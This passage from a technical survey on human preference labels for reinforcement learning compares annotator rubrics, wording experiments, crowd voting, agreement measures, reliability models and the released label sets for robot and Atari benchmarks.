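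A clip also doesn't show what happens before or after it. If a walker leans forward in the last frame, the annotator has to guess whether it is about to recover or fall, and decide whether that guess should affect the label.

### Two rubrics for the same robot

Kim and colleagues wrote their rubric for themselves, as expert annotators. Yuan and colleagues wrote theirs for crowd workers with no background in robotics and added five worked examples per task, which improved accuracy in a trial. For Walker2d the two sets of rules are very similar:

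| Situation | Kim and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | Move as far right as possible at low energy cost | The same |
| One robot is about to fall or walks abnormally | Rank it lower, even if it travelled further | The same |
| Both walk steadily | Choose the one that moved further | The same |
| Both walk badly | No separate rule; if they are about equally bad, distance decides | Choose the one that kept a normal posture for longer or travelled further |
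| Still undecided | Neutral answer allowed | "Equal" allowed |

The additional rule for two bad walks can contradict itself, since one robot may stay upright longer while the other travels further.

Both rubrics rank a fall below a shorter but steady walk, which conflicts with the scripted teacher. Suppose one walker covers more ground but is toppling as the clip ends, while another walks steadily but more slowly. Both stay up until the last frame, so both receive the full bonus for staying upright. If their energy use is similar, the scripted teacher ranks the faster walker higher, while an annotator following the rubric prefers the steady one.

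On this pair, the annotator may well judge the task reward better than the scripted teacher does. A fall ends the episode, so the toppling robot will earn nothing more, and the steady walker could easily collect the higher return over a whole episode. The scripted teacher counts only the reward earned within the segment. Other parts of the rubrics are harder to reconcile with the reward. Walking on one leg counts as abnormal even if the robot can keep it up indefinitely. On HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, Yuan and colleagues told annotators to prefer a robot that runs normally over one that flips over, however fast the flipped robot slides forward.

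The conflict is much smaller on some other tasks. For the Atari games Breakout, Enduro and Q\*bert, annotators play the game for at least ten minutes and are then instructed to choose the clip with the higher score. Differences between human and scripted labels there must come mainly from what people notice and how they judge it. On Walker2d, some of the differences come from the instructions, so even a perfectly careful annotator would produce them.

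Under the Walker2d rubrics, annotators should prefer the steadier robot no matter how much farther the other one travels. The standard reward model adds up scores, so it can reproduce this ranking only if its penalty for unsteadiness is larger than anything a robot could gain by covering more ground within a clip. That penalty carries over to policy training, where it may produce a slower, more cautious gait than the task reward favours.

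### Tie, "cannot tell" or a forced choice

Kim et al. and Yuan et al. both let annotators mark a tie. Taranovic et al. describe the standard query as a binary choice. Other studies let annotators answer "cannot tell" and discard those queries. These three designs affect training differently.

In the worked example from the first section, where the model gave the second segment a 73% chance of winning, a tie narrows the gap between the two sums with a slope of 0.23. Discarding the query does not change the gap. If the annotator has to pick a winner and guesses at random, half of the answers narrow the gap with a slope of 0.73 and half widen it with a slope of 0.27. On average, the guesses narrow the gap with a slope of 0.23, so they train the model in the same direction as ties, but with more noise.

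Forcing annotators to choose between clips can still be useful, because people who feel unsure are often right slightly more than half the time. A tie option discards that weak information. However, annotators who are forced to choose can also fall back on irrelevant habits, such as always picking the left clip when in doubt.

When a tie is the only alternative to choosing a clip, annotators use it for two different situations. Yuan and colleagues told annotators to answer "equal" if the clips showed similar performance, but also allowed it when they could not decide. Someone who finds the robots equally good and someone who can't make out what happened therefore produce the same label. The reward model is trained on both as evidence of equal quality, although the second answer contains no information about quality. Offering both "equal" and "cannot tell" would distinguish these cases with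 little extra effort.

### Experiments on instructions and wording

The clearest evidence on how much rubrics and questions affect labels comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026). The study used a simple grid world in which a vehicle earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points, each coin adds 1 and each roadblock subtracts 1. Participants learned these rewards before labelling, so the researchers could check each label against known values.

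The main experiments tested two rules for comparing segments. The first is the sum of rewards within the segment, as in the scripted teacher. The second is regret, or how much worse the segment leaves the agent than perfect play would have done. When actions have predictable results, this is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most that an ideal agent could still earn from state $s$.

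If the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, the best possible total is 45, because it loses 1 point on each of the first five moves and gains 50 on arrival. In one three-move clip, it drives straight towards the destination, scores −3 and could still earn 48, so the regret is 0. In the other, it collects two coins but ends up seven moves away. It scores −1 and could still earn 44, so the regret is 2. The clip with the coins therefore has the higher sum of rewards, even though the direct route is better when measured by regret.

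Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move participants towards one rule or the other in three ways. They displayed each segment's sum or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the number. They trained people to calculate the sum or the best possible final score, with a worked example and practice pairs with feedback. Or they changed only the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the sum and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives the share of labels that match each rule:

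| Intervention | People per condition | Sum: control → influenced | Regret: control → influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then labelling in a new grid world | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people numbers had a large effect for both rules, but the numbers require the true reward, which a real study would not have. Training had a large effect for the sum and a smaller one for regret, which people were already much closer to following before training. Changing a single question moved ten percentage points of labels towards the sum. It had no clear effect for regret, as the paper's summary reports a slight gain in accuracy but the detailed figures show a slight loss.

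In a further experiment, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added a third rule here, the change in expected return, which judges a segment by the rewards it collected and the prospects it ended with, including the effects of luck. Without random events, this rule always agrees with regret, which judges the decisions. To move people towards the third rule, the researchers asked them which path they would "prefer to start with". The share of labels matching it barely changed, from 67.8% to 69.4%. By a statistical measure of fit, the wording instead moved labels significantly towards regret, so researchers evidently can't assume that annotators will understand a question as intended.

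These figures are less precise than the number of labels suggests. Each training condition had ten people who each labelled 50 pairs, and the significance tests compare individual labels even though one person's labels are likely to resemble each other. The researchers also removed many people for poor comprehension or inattention: 9 of 19 from the control group and 9 of 19 from the group trained on the sum, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. In the wording experiment they removed 33 of 60. Differences in who remained in each group could explain some of the smaller differences in the results, but probably not the jumps of more than 20 points.

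Training also reduced the number of "can't tell" answers, because a clear rule makes queries easier to answer whether or not it is the right rule. Out of 500 queries per condition, the control group gave 27 such answers, the group trained on regret gave 9, and the group trained on the sum gave 3. The researchers discarded these answers.

### Better labels or more convenient ones

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change only how people express their goals, without changing the goals themselves. On this view, a preference label is like a survey answer. Every survey question has to be worded somehow, and vague wording isn't neutral. The question "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each annotator to decide whether to consider future outcomes. If annotators decide differently, the reward model is trained on answers to different questions. Instructions that specify whether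 to consider future outcomes should make the labels more useful.

The results support this for regret. When the learning method assumed regret, labels from people trained on regret produced a reward that led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's labels did. The training does not seem to have simply taught participants more about the rewards, because their labels should then have fitted both rules better than everyone else's, and they did not.

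The case for the sum is weaker. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for the sum. People trained on the sum were therefore applying a rule they often thought gave the wrong answer. During labelling, they answered the question "which path has the highest score so far?", which requires a calculation rather than a preference.

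The effect on the learned rewards was also mixed. With a learning method that assumes people judge clips by the sum, labels pushed towards the sum generally led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's labels when the researchers displayed the numbers, changed the question or had people trained on the sum label clips in a new grid world. When trained people labelled clips in the original grid world, however, their labels did poorly, even though they fit the model's assumptions closely. This was partly because too few pairs included a clip that reached the destination early. Such pairs help to fix the constant that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves open, and results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial labels for them.

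In every control group, people's labels matched regret more often than the sum. This suggests that looking ahead is part of how people naturally judge behaviour, and it makes the Walker2d rubrics look sensible, since marking down a robot that is about to fall is a rough way of counting the future. But the rubrics also push annotators away from the sum that the standard reward model assumes. This mismatch may be less harmful than it sounds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a result by Knox and colleagues that a sum-based model trained on regret-based labels learns how good each action is compared with the best one available, which can still guide a policy well.

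All of this evidence comes from three-move clips in grid worlds whose rewards participants already knew. Even in the transfer experiment, people learned the rewards of the new world before labelling. Training in that experiment did not shift labels towards regret, probably because it was tiring. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated their own ability to apply the rule lower than people trained on the sum did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave robotics to future work.

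For robot benchmarks, the main danger is choosing between instructions by how closely the annotators' labels agree with the scripted teacher's. Annotators trained to add up speed and ignore an approaching fall would agree more closely, but only by repeating the scripted teacher's mistakes. It is safer to have a few experts label some pairs without a rubric, then ask them where they disagree with the rubric's answers and why.

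## Filtering labels and combining several annotators

However good the instructions are, some annotators will misread them, lose concentration or click at random. Researchers with a fixed number of answers to collect can either ask one person about each query and screen the annotators, or ask many people about each query and combine their answers.

Yuan and colleagues used screening for Uni-RLHF. They paid about 100 novices aged 18 to 45 and stored one label per query, typically for 2,000 queries per task. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple used voting instead in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), with 50 people answering every query. Their three tasks took 2,033 people and roughly 280,000 answers, enough to label about 140 tasks of Uni-RLHF's usual size with one answer per query.

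### Screening annotators with expert labels

Yuan and colleagues mixed a few queries they had labelled themselves into the annotators' work, and discarded labels when accuracy on these queries fell below a threshold. They also reviewed labels during collection and revised the task description where it caused problems.

They tested the procedure on one driving task, a left turn across an intersection. They first labelled 300 samples themselves. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 samples each under three conditions: with only the task description, with five worked examples added, and with both the examples and the filters. Accuracy improved at each step, and the final labels agreed with the researchers' own 98% of the time.

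This figure probably overstates what screening can achieve on other tasks, because the left-turn rubric is nearly mechanical. A car that reaches the finish beats one that does not, and a car that crashes or leaves the road loses to one that does neither. If these rules don't settle it, the faster car wins, though annotators may call a tie when the speeds are nearly equal. They don't have to judge whether the driving looks smooth or natural, whereas on Walker2d they have to decide whether a gait is abnormal, and careful people can disagree about that.

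The last step of the test is also partly circular, because the filter removes labels from people who disagree with the authors and the test then measures agreement with the authors. Some of the improvement may also come from practice, if the same five workers went through the conditions in order. The test shows that novices can learn to apply the authors' rules, but not whether those rules describe good driving.

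A small set of check items is also an imprecise filter. If annotators must get at least 8 of 10 items right, someone who guesses between two clips has about a 5% chance of passing, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. But someone who is right only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance. Doubling the test to 20 items with a pass mark of 16 lowers this to 24%.

Some groups screen annotators against each other rather than against experts. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026), a test set about which robot actions are socially appropriate, gave each candidate 20 sample items and removed everyone with a below-average agreement score. This rule excludes somebody even when all the candidates are good. Four of the remaining eight annotators then judged each video, and actions without a strong consensus were dropped. This filtering is reasonable for a test set, where each item needs a defensible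 answer, but it also removes the hardest cases.

Either kind of filter can change what the labels express, as well as how noisy they are. In a language-model study, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators who gave highly inconsistent answers about harmful text. This flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent annotators had only been adding random noise, removing them should not have moved the ratings so far in one direction. Nobody has reported the same test for robot clips, but an annotator who consistently dislikes a lurching gait would fail a speed-based check, as would a careless one.

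### Apple's design: fifty votes per query

Metcalf and colleagues used the stand, walk and run tasks for the two-legged walker in the DeepMind Control Suite. Their study was online, and the procedure for each task was as follows:

1. The walker acts at random for 1,000 steps, then explores for 9,000 steps without any information about the task.
2. A disagreement sampler selects 200 pairs of clips.
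3. Fifty people read a description of the task and say which clip is the better example of it. They can choose either clip, "equal" or "cannot tell".
4. The most common answer becomes the label. If that answer is "cannot tell", the researchers drop the query.
5. A random 100 of the remaining labels go into training the reward model, and the policy trains on the new reward for 20,000 steps.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until there have been ten rounds of labelling, the last at step 190,000. The policy then continues training without new labels up to step 500,000.

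Collecting 200 labels to use 100 left room for dropped queries. The crowd never rejected more than 27 in a round, so at least 173 always remained. The first round used the same clips for all three tasks because the walker had not yet begun to learn any of them, so Metcalf and colleagues could compare how people judged identical clips as examples of standing, walking and running.

Participants came from 46 countries through an internal Apple platform, which required them to read English and did not let anyone answer the same query twice. The platform kept them anonymous, so the researchers had no information about their backgrounds. Participants gave an average of 138 answers each, with a range of 1 to 1,897. Each vote counted equally, and the published procedure includes no check items.

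For comparison, Metcalf and colleagues also trained policies with a scripted teacher and with the task reward, and reported averages over ten runs. Ten rounds of 200 queries with 50 votes each would give 100,000 votes per task, or 300,000 for all three tasks. They collected about 280,000 votes in total, too few for a separate crowd to have labeled each run. The ten runs must therefore have shared one set of votes per task, so the variation between them does not show how much the results would change with new annotators.

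Fifty votes are far more than necessary if annotators make independent mistakes. When each person picks the better of two clips 70% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right 78% of the time, among five 84%, among eleven 92%, and among fifty 99.8%. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so votes. Adding votes does not correct a mistake that most annotators share, such as overlooking energy use that the clip does not show.

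For training alone, labelling new queries is probably more useful than collecting repeated votes on the same ones. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so training on 50 separate votes for one pair is equivalent to training on their average with 50 times the weight. Repeated votes reduce the noise on that pair but add no new behaviour to the training data. Their main advantage is that they show how much people disagree.

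### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of queries on which everybody gives the same answer, but this depends on the number of people and on luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance. For one query with $n$ votes, of which $n_j$ went to option $j$, the share of pairs of annotators who agree is

$$P = \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If $\bar P$ is the average of this share over all queries and $p_j$ is the share of all votes that went to option $j$, then

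$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce. For a vote of 40 to 10, $P$ is $(40 \times 39 + 10 \times 9)/(50 \times 49)$, or 0.67. If every query split this way and the left and right clips won equally often, $P_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.35.

In the Apple study, kappa across the three tasks rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. With only two options, these values would correspond to typical votes of about 34 to 16 and 42 to 8, but this is only a rough guide because the annotators had four options. In the first round they compared two walkers thrashing about on the floor, while later pairs more often included one clip that was clearly better, so the rise does not mean that the annotators improved.

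Higher agreement also did not guarantee a better policy. Agreement peaked in the final rounds, when policies trained on crowd labels began to fall behind those trained on scripted labels. Even when fifty people agree on which of two clips is better, their labels can give the reward model too little information about how to improve on both.

Kappa describes a whole set of queries. To rank individual queries, Metcalf and colleagues defined an agreement score:

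$$A = c\left(\frac{\lVert x \rVert_2}{\lVert u \rVert_2} - 1\right)$$

Here $x$ lists the share of votes for each option, $u$ lists equal shares, and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. The score should be 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. With two options, this requires $c = 1/(\sqrt 2 - 1)$, or about 2.41. The paper prints $c = \sqrt 2 - 1$, which must be a mistake because a unanimous vote would then score only 0.17.

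For a vote of 40 to 10, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The length of $x$ is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.04}$, or 0.825, and the length of $u$ is 0.707. Their ratio is 1.166, so the score is $2.41 \times 0.166$, or about 0.40.

The misprint doesn't affect the ranking of queries, since the constant multiplies every score equally. The number of options does matter, and the paper is unclear about it. The formula's description refers to two equal shares of 0.5, while one of the figure captions refers to four possible responses. With four options, the correct constant is 1. The two versions give quite different scores, if the two-option version counts an "equal" vote as half a vote for each clip:

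| Votes | Score with two options | Score with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for one clip | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 30 to 20 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 25 to 25 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 50 for "equal" | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Metcalf and colleagues call scores below 0.4 weak preferences and report that most first-round queries scored in this range. On the two-option scale, this range includes every majority narrower than four to one. A vote of 38 to 12 therefore counts as weak, although it is still a very reliable indication of what this crowd prefers.

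These measures are hard to compare across studies. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators chose the better of two robot videos for 200 pairs in each of two settings, and were unanimous on 78.5% and 80.0% of them. Random choices would be unanimous 25% of the time. If the left and right videos won equally often, these results correspond to kappas of about 0.71 and 0.73, well above the 0.45 at Apple. However, a third of the pairs compared a success with a failure, which is usually an easy choice, and annotators could not answer "equal".

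Many studies cannot report agreement because each annotator saw different clips. This was true of the crowd labels in *AlignDiff* (2023), which compared simulated robots on qualities such as speed, height and "humanness". The researchers later asked three of the annotators to label the same 100 pairs. Agreement was lower on humanness, the most abstract quality, although the calculation left out "equivalent" answers. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five people also labelled separate random samples. Most of their average scores pointed the same way, but the differences could have come from either the people or the clips. Giving everyone a small shared set of queries from the start would avoid this problem.

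### Keeping only the queries people agree on

Once agreement scores are available, an obvious way to clean the labels is to discard queries on which people disagreed. Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the first round. They trained one reward model on the 100 queries with the highest agreement, another on the 100 with the lowest, and others on a random 100, then trained policies for 20,000 steps. The scores below divide each policy's reward by that of a policy trained on the task reward:

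| Queries used for training | Walk | Stand | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

Low-agreement queries gave the worst policy on every task, so agreement is related to how useful a label is. But selecting high-agreement queries did worse than selecting at random on two tasks, and on the third the difference was within one standard deviation. The scores of about 1 for running don't mean the walker could run, because the policy trained on the task reward had also barely started to learn.

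However, the test was weaker than it sounds. Only about 30 queries per task had even moderate agreement in the first round, with kappas of 0.49 to 0.54, so the "highest agreement" group consisted mostly of queries on which people disagreed. The two groups of 100 also shared 27 queries, because only 173 were usable. The experiment provides good evidence against discarding disputed queries from an early round, but little evidence about whether to discard them from a large dataset with thousands of clear ones.

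One possible explanation is that obvious pairs alone don't constrain how the reward model scores similar clips relative to each other. Suppose clip A shows a walker standing upright, clip B shows one standing with a slight stoop, and clip C shows one lying on the floor. Everyone prefers A to C and B to C, but the vote between A and B is 25 to 25. Without the tied query, the reward model has to score A and B above C, but it can score A far above B or B far above A and still fit every label. With the tied query, it also has to give A and B similar scores, which keeps the policy from optimizing for a difference that people don't care about.

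The size of a majority is also informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model matches a vote share of $p$ when the gap between the two segments' summed rewards is $\log(p/(1-p))$. This gap is 1.39 for a vote of 40 to 10 and 0.08 for a vote of 26 to 24. A majority vote gives both the same label, and the loss for that label keeps falling as the gap grows. Using the vote share as the label, 0.8 or 0.52, preserves the difference and requires no additional votes.

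*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) tested this idea on feedback from 50 people, who watched an agent play three visual games for 5 or 10 minutes each and rated it continuously from −1 to 1 instead of comparing clips. The study produced preference labels by comparing each person's ratings within 5-second windows, counting ratings that differed by at most 5% of the full range as ties. It then trained a separate reward model for each person, and the 50 models voted on pairs of clips. In all three games, labels that preserved the degree of agreement led to better policies than majority labels.

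The result supports keeping vote shares, but it is indirect evidence for the Apple case because the votes came from models. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that crowd labels beat scripted ones in the first round because the scripted teacher never gave tie labels, but they did not test this by removing only the ties. The low-agreement group also did worst, so near-ties can help only alongside clearer queries. If the agreement score used four options, unanimous ties ranked among the highest-agreement queries, so the loss of ties would be a less convincing explanation.

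### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Majority voting gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. Reliability models instead weight annotators by their estimated accuracy, without expert labels. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene among the earliest. The 1979 model starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each annotator matches them. It then recalculates the labels, giving accurate annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

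Suppose one annotator is correct 90% of the time and three others are correct 60% of the time. If the three prefer the left clip and the first prefers the right clip, a majority vote chooses the left clip. But if their errors are independent and neither clip is favoured in advance, the odds in favour of the right clip are $9/1.5^3$, or about 2.7 to 1. A reliability model with correct estimates of the annotators' accuracies would therefore choose the right clip.

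Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, built this idea into reward learning. They started from an earlier model, Crowd-BT, in which annotator $w$ reports the true preference with probability $\alpha_w$ and the opposite otherwise. If the reward model predicts that the second clip is better with probability $P$, the probability that annotator $w$ says so is

$$P_w = \alpha_w P + (1 - \alpha_w)(1 - P)$$

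When $\alpha_w$ is 0.5, the result is 0.5 whatever the reward model predicts, so the annotator's labels have no effect on training. For more reliable annotators, the formula limits how much a wrong label can affect training. In the worked example from the first section, a contradictory label changed the gap with a slope of 0.73 and an agreeing one with a slope of 0.27. With $\alpha_w = 0.7$, these slopes become 0.19 and 0.13, so a wrong label has about 1.5 times as much influence as a right one, down from nearly three times.

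Replacing every $\alpha_w$ in the formula with $1 - \alpha_w$ and reversing every preference gives exactly the same fit. It's therefore impossible to tell from the data alone whether most annotators are right or wrong, so the method has to assume that most are right. Zhang and Kashima do this by initially treating all labels as correct and setting reliability close to 0.99.

Their version, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates reliability separately for each label, using a small network that takes in the annotator's identity, other annotators' answers to the same query and the reward model's prediction. Someone who is usually right can therefore receive a low weight on a query where trusted annotators disagree with them.

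Zhang and Kashima compared Deep Crowd-BT with majority voting and with ordinary training on all labels, using recorded play from four Atari games. Deep Crowd-BT gave the best final policies on Seaquest and Enduro. On Breakout and BeamRider, majority voting reached similar final scores but took longer to reach them. Deep Crowd-BT's extra complexity did not always help, since plain Crowd-BT did slightly better on Breakout.

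Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, used a simpler calculation called the spectral meta-learner. It records each answer as +1 or −1 and measures how strongly each pair of annotators agrees across all queries. If errors are independent, two people's answers can move together only because both follow the truth. When the two answers are equally common, the covariance between annotators with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ is

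$$(2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

This is 0.64 for two annotators who are right 90% of the time, 0.16 for one at 90% and one at 60%, and 0.04 for two at 60%. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives weights roughly proportional to $2p - 1$, and the weighted sum of the votes decides the label. The 90% annotator above would have four times the weight of each 60% annotator, and would again outvote all three combined.

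Chhan and colleagues compared this method with majority voting in 300 crowds of 7, 11 or 15 annotators. The method produced fewer wrong labels in about 90% of the crowds, but the improvement was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points. It helped most when annotators differed widely in accuracy. They then trained policies on three locomotion tasks with labels from two chosen crowds. The method led to better policies than majority voting on all three tasks with the crowd where it had reduced errors by about 4 percentage points, but it had little benefit with the crowd where it had made little difference to the errors.

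A reliability model can also treat annotators who have a different goal as inaccurate. Chhan and colleagues set up a crowd in which 11 annotators wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the majority's weights were above about zero and the minority's were below. The method could therefore identify the minority, but it would also ignore their votes or count them in reverse when producing a single label. Later in training, faster hops were usually also higher, so both groups preferred the same clips and the weights no longer separated them.

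### Real crowds and simulated ones

These experiments did not test either reliability model on real annotators. Zhang and Kashima simulated 2,500 annotators, each with a fixed chance of answering correctly that averaged 70%. Chhan and colleagues used B-Pref's error model and chose settings that gave most annotators error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had measured in people. The amount of error is therefore realistic, but its pattern is not, because the simulated annotators err independently, as the spectral method assumes. Real people who watch the same misleading clip may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make them look reliable.

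The word "crowd" in a title is therefore a poor guide to where the labels came from, even in recent work. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies users with different goals but shared safety concerns, and generates all its control-task labels from known reward functions. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts 30 simulated users into groups with similar tastes and trains one policy per group. These users are programs that put different weights on qualities such as stability and energy efficiency, and the researchers leave studies with real people to future work.

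Results with people are scarcer and less direct. Ji and Chen found that combining the reward models of all 50 participants worked about as well as combining those of the 15 with the highest cognitive test scores. When each policy relied on a single participant's reward model, including the other 35 participants lowered the average results. This suggests that combining annotators can make screening less important, at least when feedback consists of ratings. Training one reward model on all the ratings worked well in the bowling game but worse than voting in the two more complex games.

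*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* includes an experiment with Uni-RLHF's crowd labels and suggests that the labels may mix several distinct preferences that its algorithms struggle to capture. If so, a method that tolerates random mistakes would not solve the problem. *RIME* (2024) proposes such a method to let ordinary users label control tasks without expert knowledge. Noise-tolerant training can complement screening, but when two groups of annotators are each consistent but disagree, it cannot determine which group the policy should follow.

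A real test of reliability models needs annotator identities and several answers per query. Apple's design provides plenty of answers, but the average participant saw only about 2% of the 6,000 combinations of task and query. Zhang and Kashima's method can handle such gaps, while the spectral method in Crowd-PrefRL requires every annotator to label every query. Testing the spectral method on people could still be cheap, since fifteen people labelling the same 200 queries would give 3,000 answers, about 1% of what Apple collected.

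## The released label sets and how to reuse them

Researchers who cannot recruit annotators can reuse labels that another group has released. Reuse costs almost nothing and lets them compare methods on the same labels. But they are limited to the original group's choices of tasks, clips and instructions, and the released files are easy to misread.

Three groups produced most of the human labels for these benchmarks. One of them, An and colleagues, also reused some of Kim and colleagues' labels.

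| Labels | Labellers | Tasks | Queries per task | Steps per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The authors | AntMaze medium (2 datasets); Hopper and Walker2d medium-expert; Robomimic lift and can, one skilled operator | 100 | 100 |
| Kim and colleagues | The authors | Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay; Robomimic lift and can, six operators | 500 | 100 |
| Kim and colleagues | The authors | AntMaze large (2 datasets) | 1,000 | 100 |
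| An and colleagues | The authors | HalfCheetah medium-replay | 500 | 100 |
| An and colleagues | The authors | HalfCheetah medium-expert; Kitchen-partial; Kitchen-mixed | 100 | 100 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd workers | 9 locomotion and 6 AntMaze datasets | 2,000 | 200 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd workers | 6 Adroit datasets; 3 driving tasks | 2,000 | 50 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd workers | 5 Atari games | 2,000 | 40 |
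| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd workers | DeepMind Control walker, five attributes | 4,000 | 200 |

All of these sets allow a tie, and none has a separate "cannot tell" answer. Kim and colleagues' 12 datasets contain 4,600 queries in total, and An and colleagues' four contain 800, while Yuan and colleagues provide 58,000 ordinary comparisons.

The papers do not describe the releases completely. An and colleagues took 100-query sets for two Adroit pen datasets from Kim and colleagues' release, although the latter's paper, Preference Transformer, doesn't mention labelling any Adroit task. Nobody has published the instructions for those labels, so a researcher who uses them has to guess how the labellers were told to judge the pen-twirling.

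Kim and colleagues may have swapped two dataset names in the Preference Transformer paper, which would explain some of its implausibly short labelling times. They report one to two hours for the AntMaze-large and medium-expert locomotion sets, and at most 10 minutes for everything else. If they swapped medium-expert and medium-replay, the medium-replay labels took 7 to 14 seconds each and the medium-expert labels 6 seconds or less, both believable. But a swap would not explain the times for the 500-query Robomimic sets.

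### Counting labels

Yuan and colleagues describe their collection as more than 15 million steps across 30 tasks, or "15 million annotation" in their conference slides. The number refers to frames of behaviour and is about 240 times the number of labelled queries, which is 62,000. Counting one clip per query, the locomotion and AntMaze sets contain 15 × 2,000 × 200, or 6 million steps. The Adroit and driving sets add 0.9 million, the Atari sets 0.4 million and the walker set 0.8 million, which brings the total to 8.1 million. Each query has two clips, so annotators saw 16.2 million steps.

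For each of the walker set's 4,000 queries, annotators compared two clips on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and resemblance to a human, giving 20,000 answers in total. An ordinary reward model cannot be trained on these answers directly, because annotators may prefer one clip on speed and the other on stride.

Yuan and colleagues also report results for three Adroit datasets of expert behaviour (pen, door and hammer) that appear neither in their list of label sets nor in their annotator instructions. Crowd workers may have labelled these datasets without the list being updated. Alternatively, the reward models may have been trained on labels for the human or cloned datasets, which use the same simulated hand, in which case the scores would test how well a reward model transfers to new data. A researcher should look for the corresponding label files in the Uni-RLHF repository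 before citing the scores as results with labels on expert data.

The list also leaves out smaller sets, such as the extra labels used to compare query samplers and the keypoints for two mazes. Adding the two mazes to the 30 listed tasks gives 32, the number of tasks on the slides.

Programs can also inflate counts by turning labels of progress or success into comparisons between recordings, the kind of data that Robometer (2026), a general reward model for robots, learns from. If people mark 100 recordings as successes and 100 as failures, pairing every success with every failure yields 10,000 comparisons from 200 human judgements, even though nobody has compared two recordings. These derived comparisons also contain no information about which of two successes was smoother or safer. Any count of human preference labels should therefore include only the pairs that a person compared, and list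 the derived ones separately.

### Where the labels are

Two groups added small human-labelled sets for Meta-World in 2026. For PAWS, Taranovic and colleagues had ten people who were not authors make 500 comparisons per task. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected labels from four participants for *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which uses a pretrained video model to extend a few labels to many unlabelled pairs of similar-looking clips. Both groups rely mainly on computed labels and use the human sets to check their methods.

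| Labels | Where to look | What the researchers announced | Evidence of later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Preference Transformer project site and GitHub repository | Public release of the labels | An and colleagues used them in 2023 |
| An and colleagues | DPPO repository on GitHub | Code; no separate mention of the new labels | None found |
| Yuan and colleagues | Uni-RLHF project site | Open, reusable label sets | A 2026 paper on subspace inference used the crowd labels |
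| Taranovic and colleagues | PAWS project page | Code | None found |
| Luu and colleagues | VOTP repository on GitHub | Code | None found |

There is good evidence that the two larger collections are accessible, but only weak evidence for the rest. Taranovic and colleagues and Luu and colleagues both point readers to code, which may not include the human labels. Researchers who need those labels, or An and colleagues' Kitchen labels, can check the repositories first but may need to write to the authors.

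The papers by Kim, An and Yuan and their colleagues state no licence for the labels, so permission to redistribute them depends on the terms in each repository. SMARTlab-Purdue released *PrefMMT* (2024), a transformer reward model that builds on Kim and colleagues' code, under the permissive MIT licence, but that licence cannot grant rights over labels that belong to somebody else.

Votes from online studies such as Apple's are useful only with the recorded clips. Labels on D4RL are easier to share because anyone can download the behaviour data separately.

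### Matching labels to the recordings

A label file can store the states and actions of both segments, or only their positions in the dataset. Positions take much less space, but they identify the right segments only if the new user loads the recordings in the original order.

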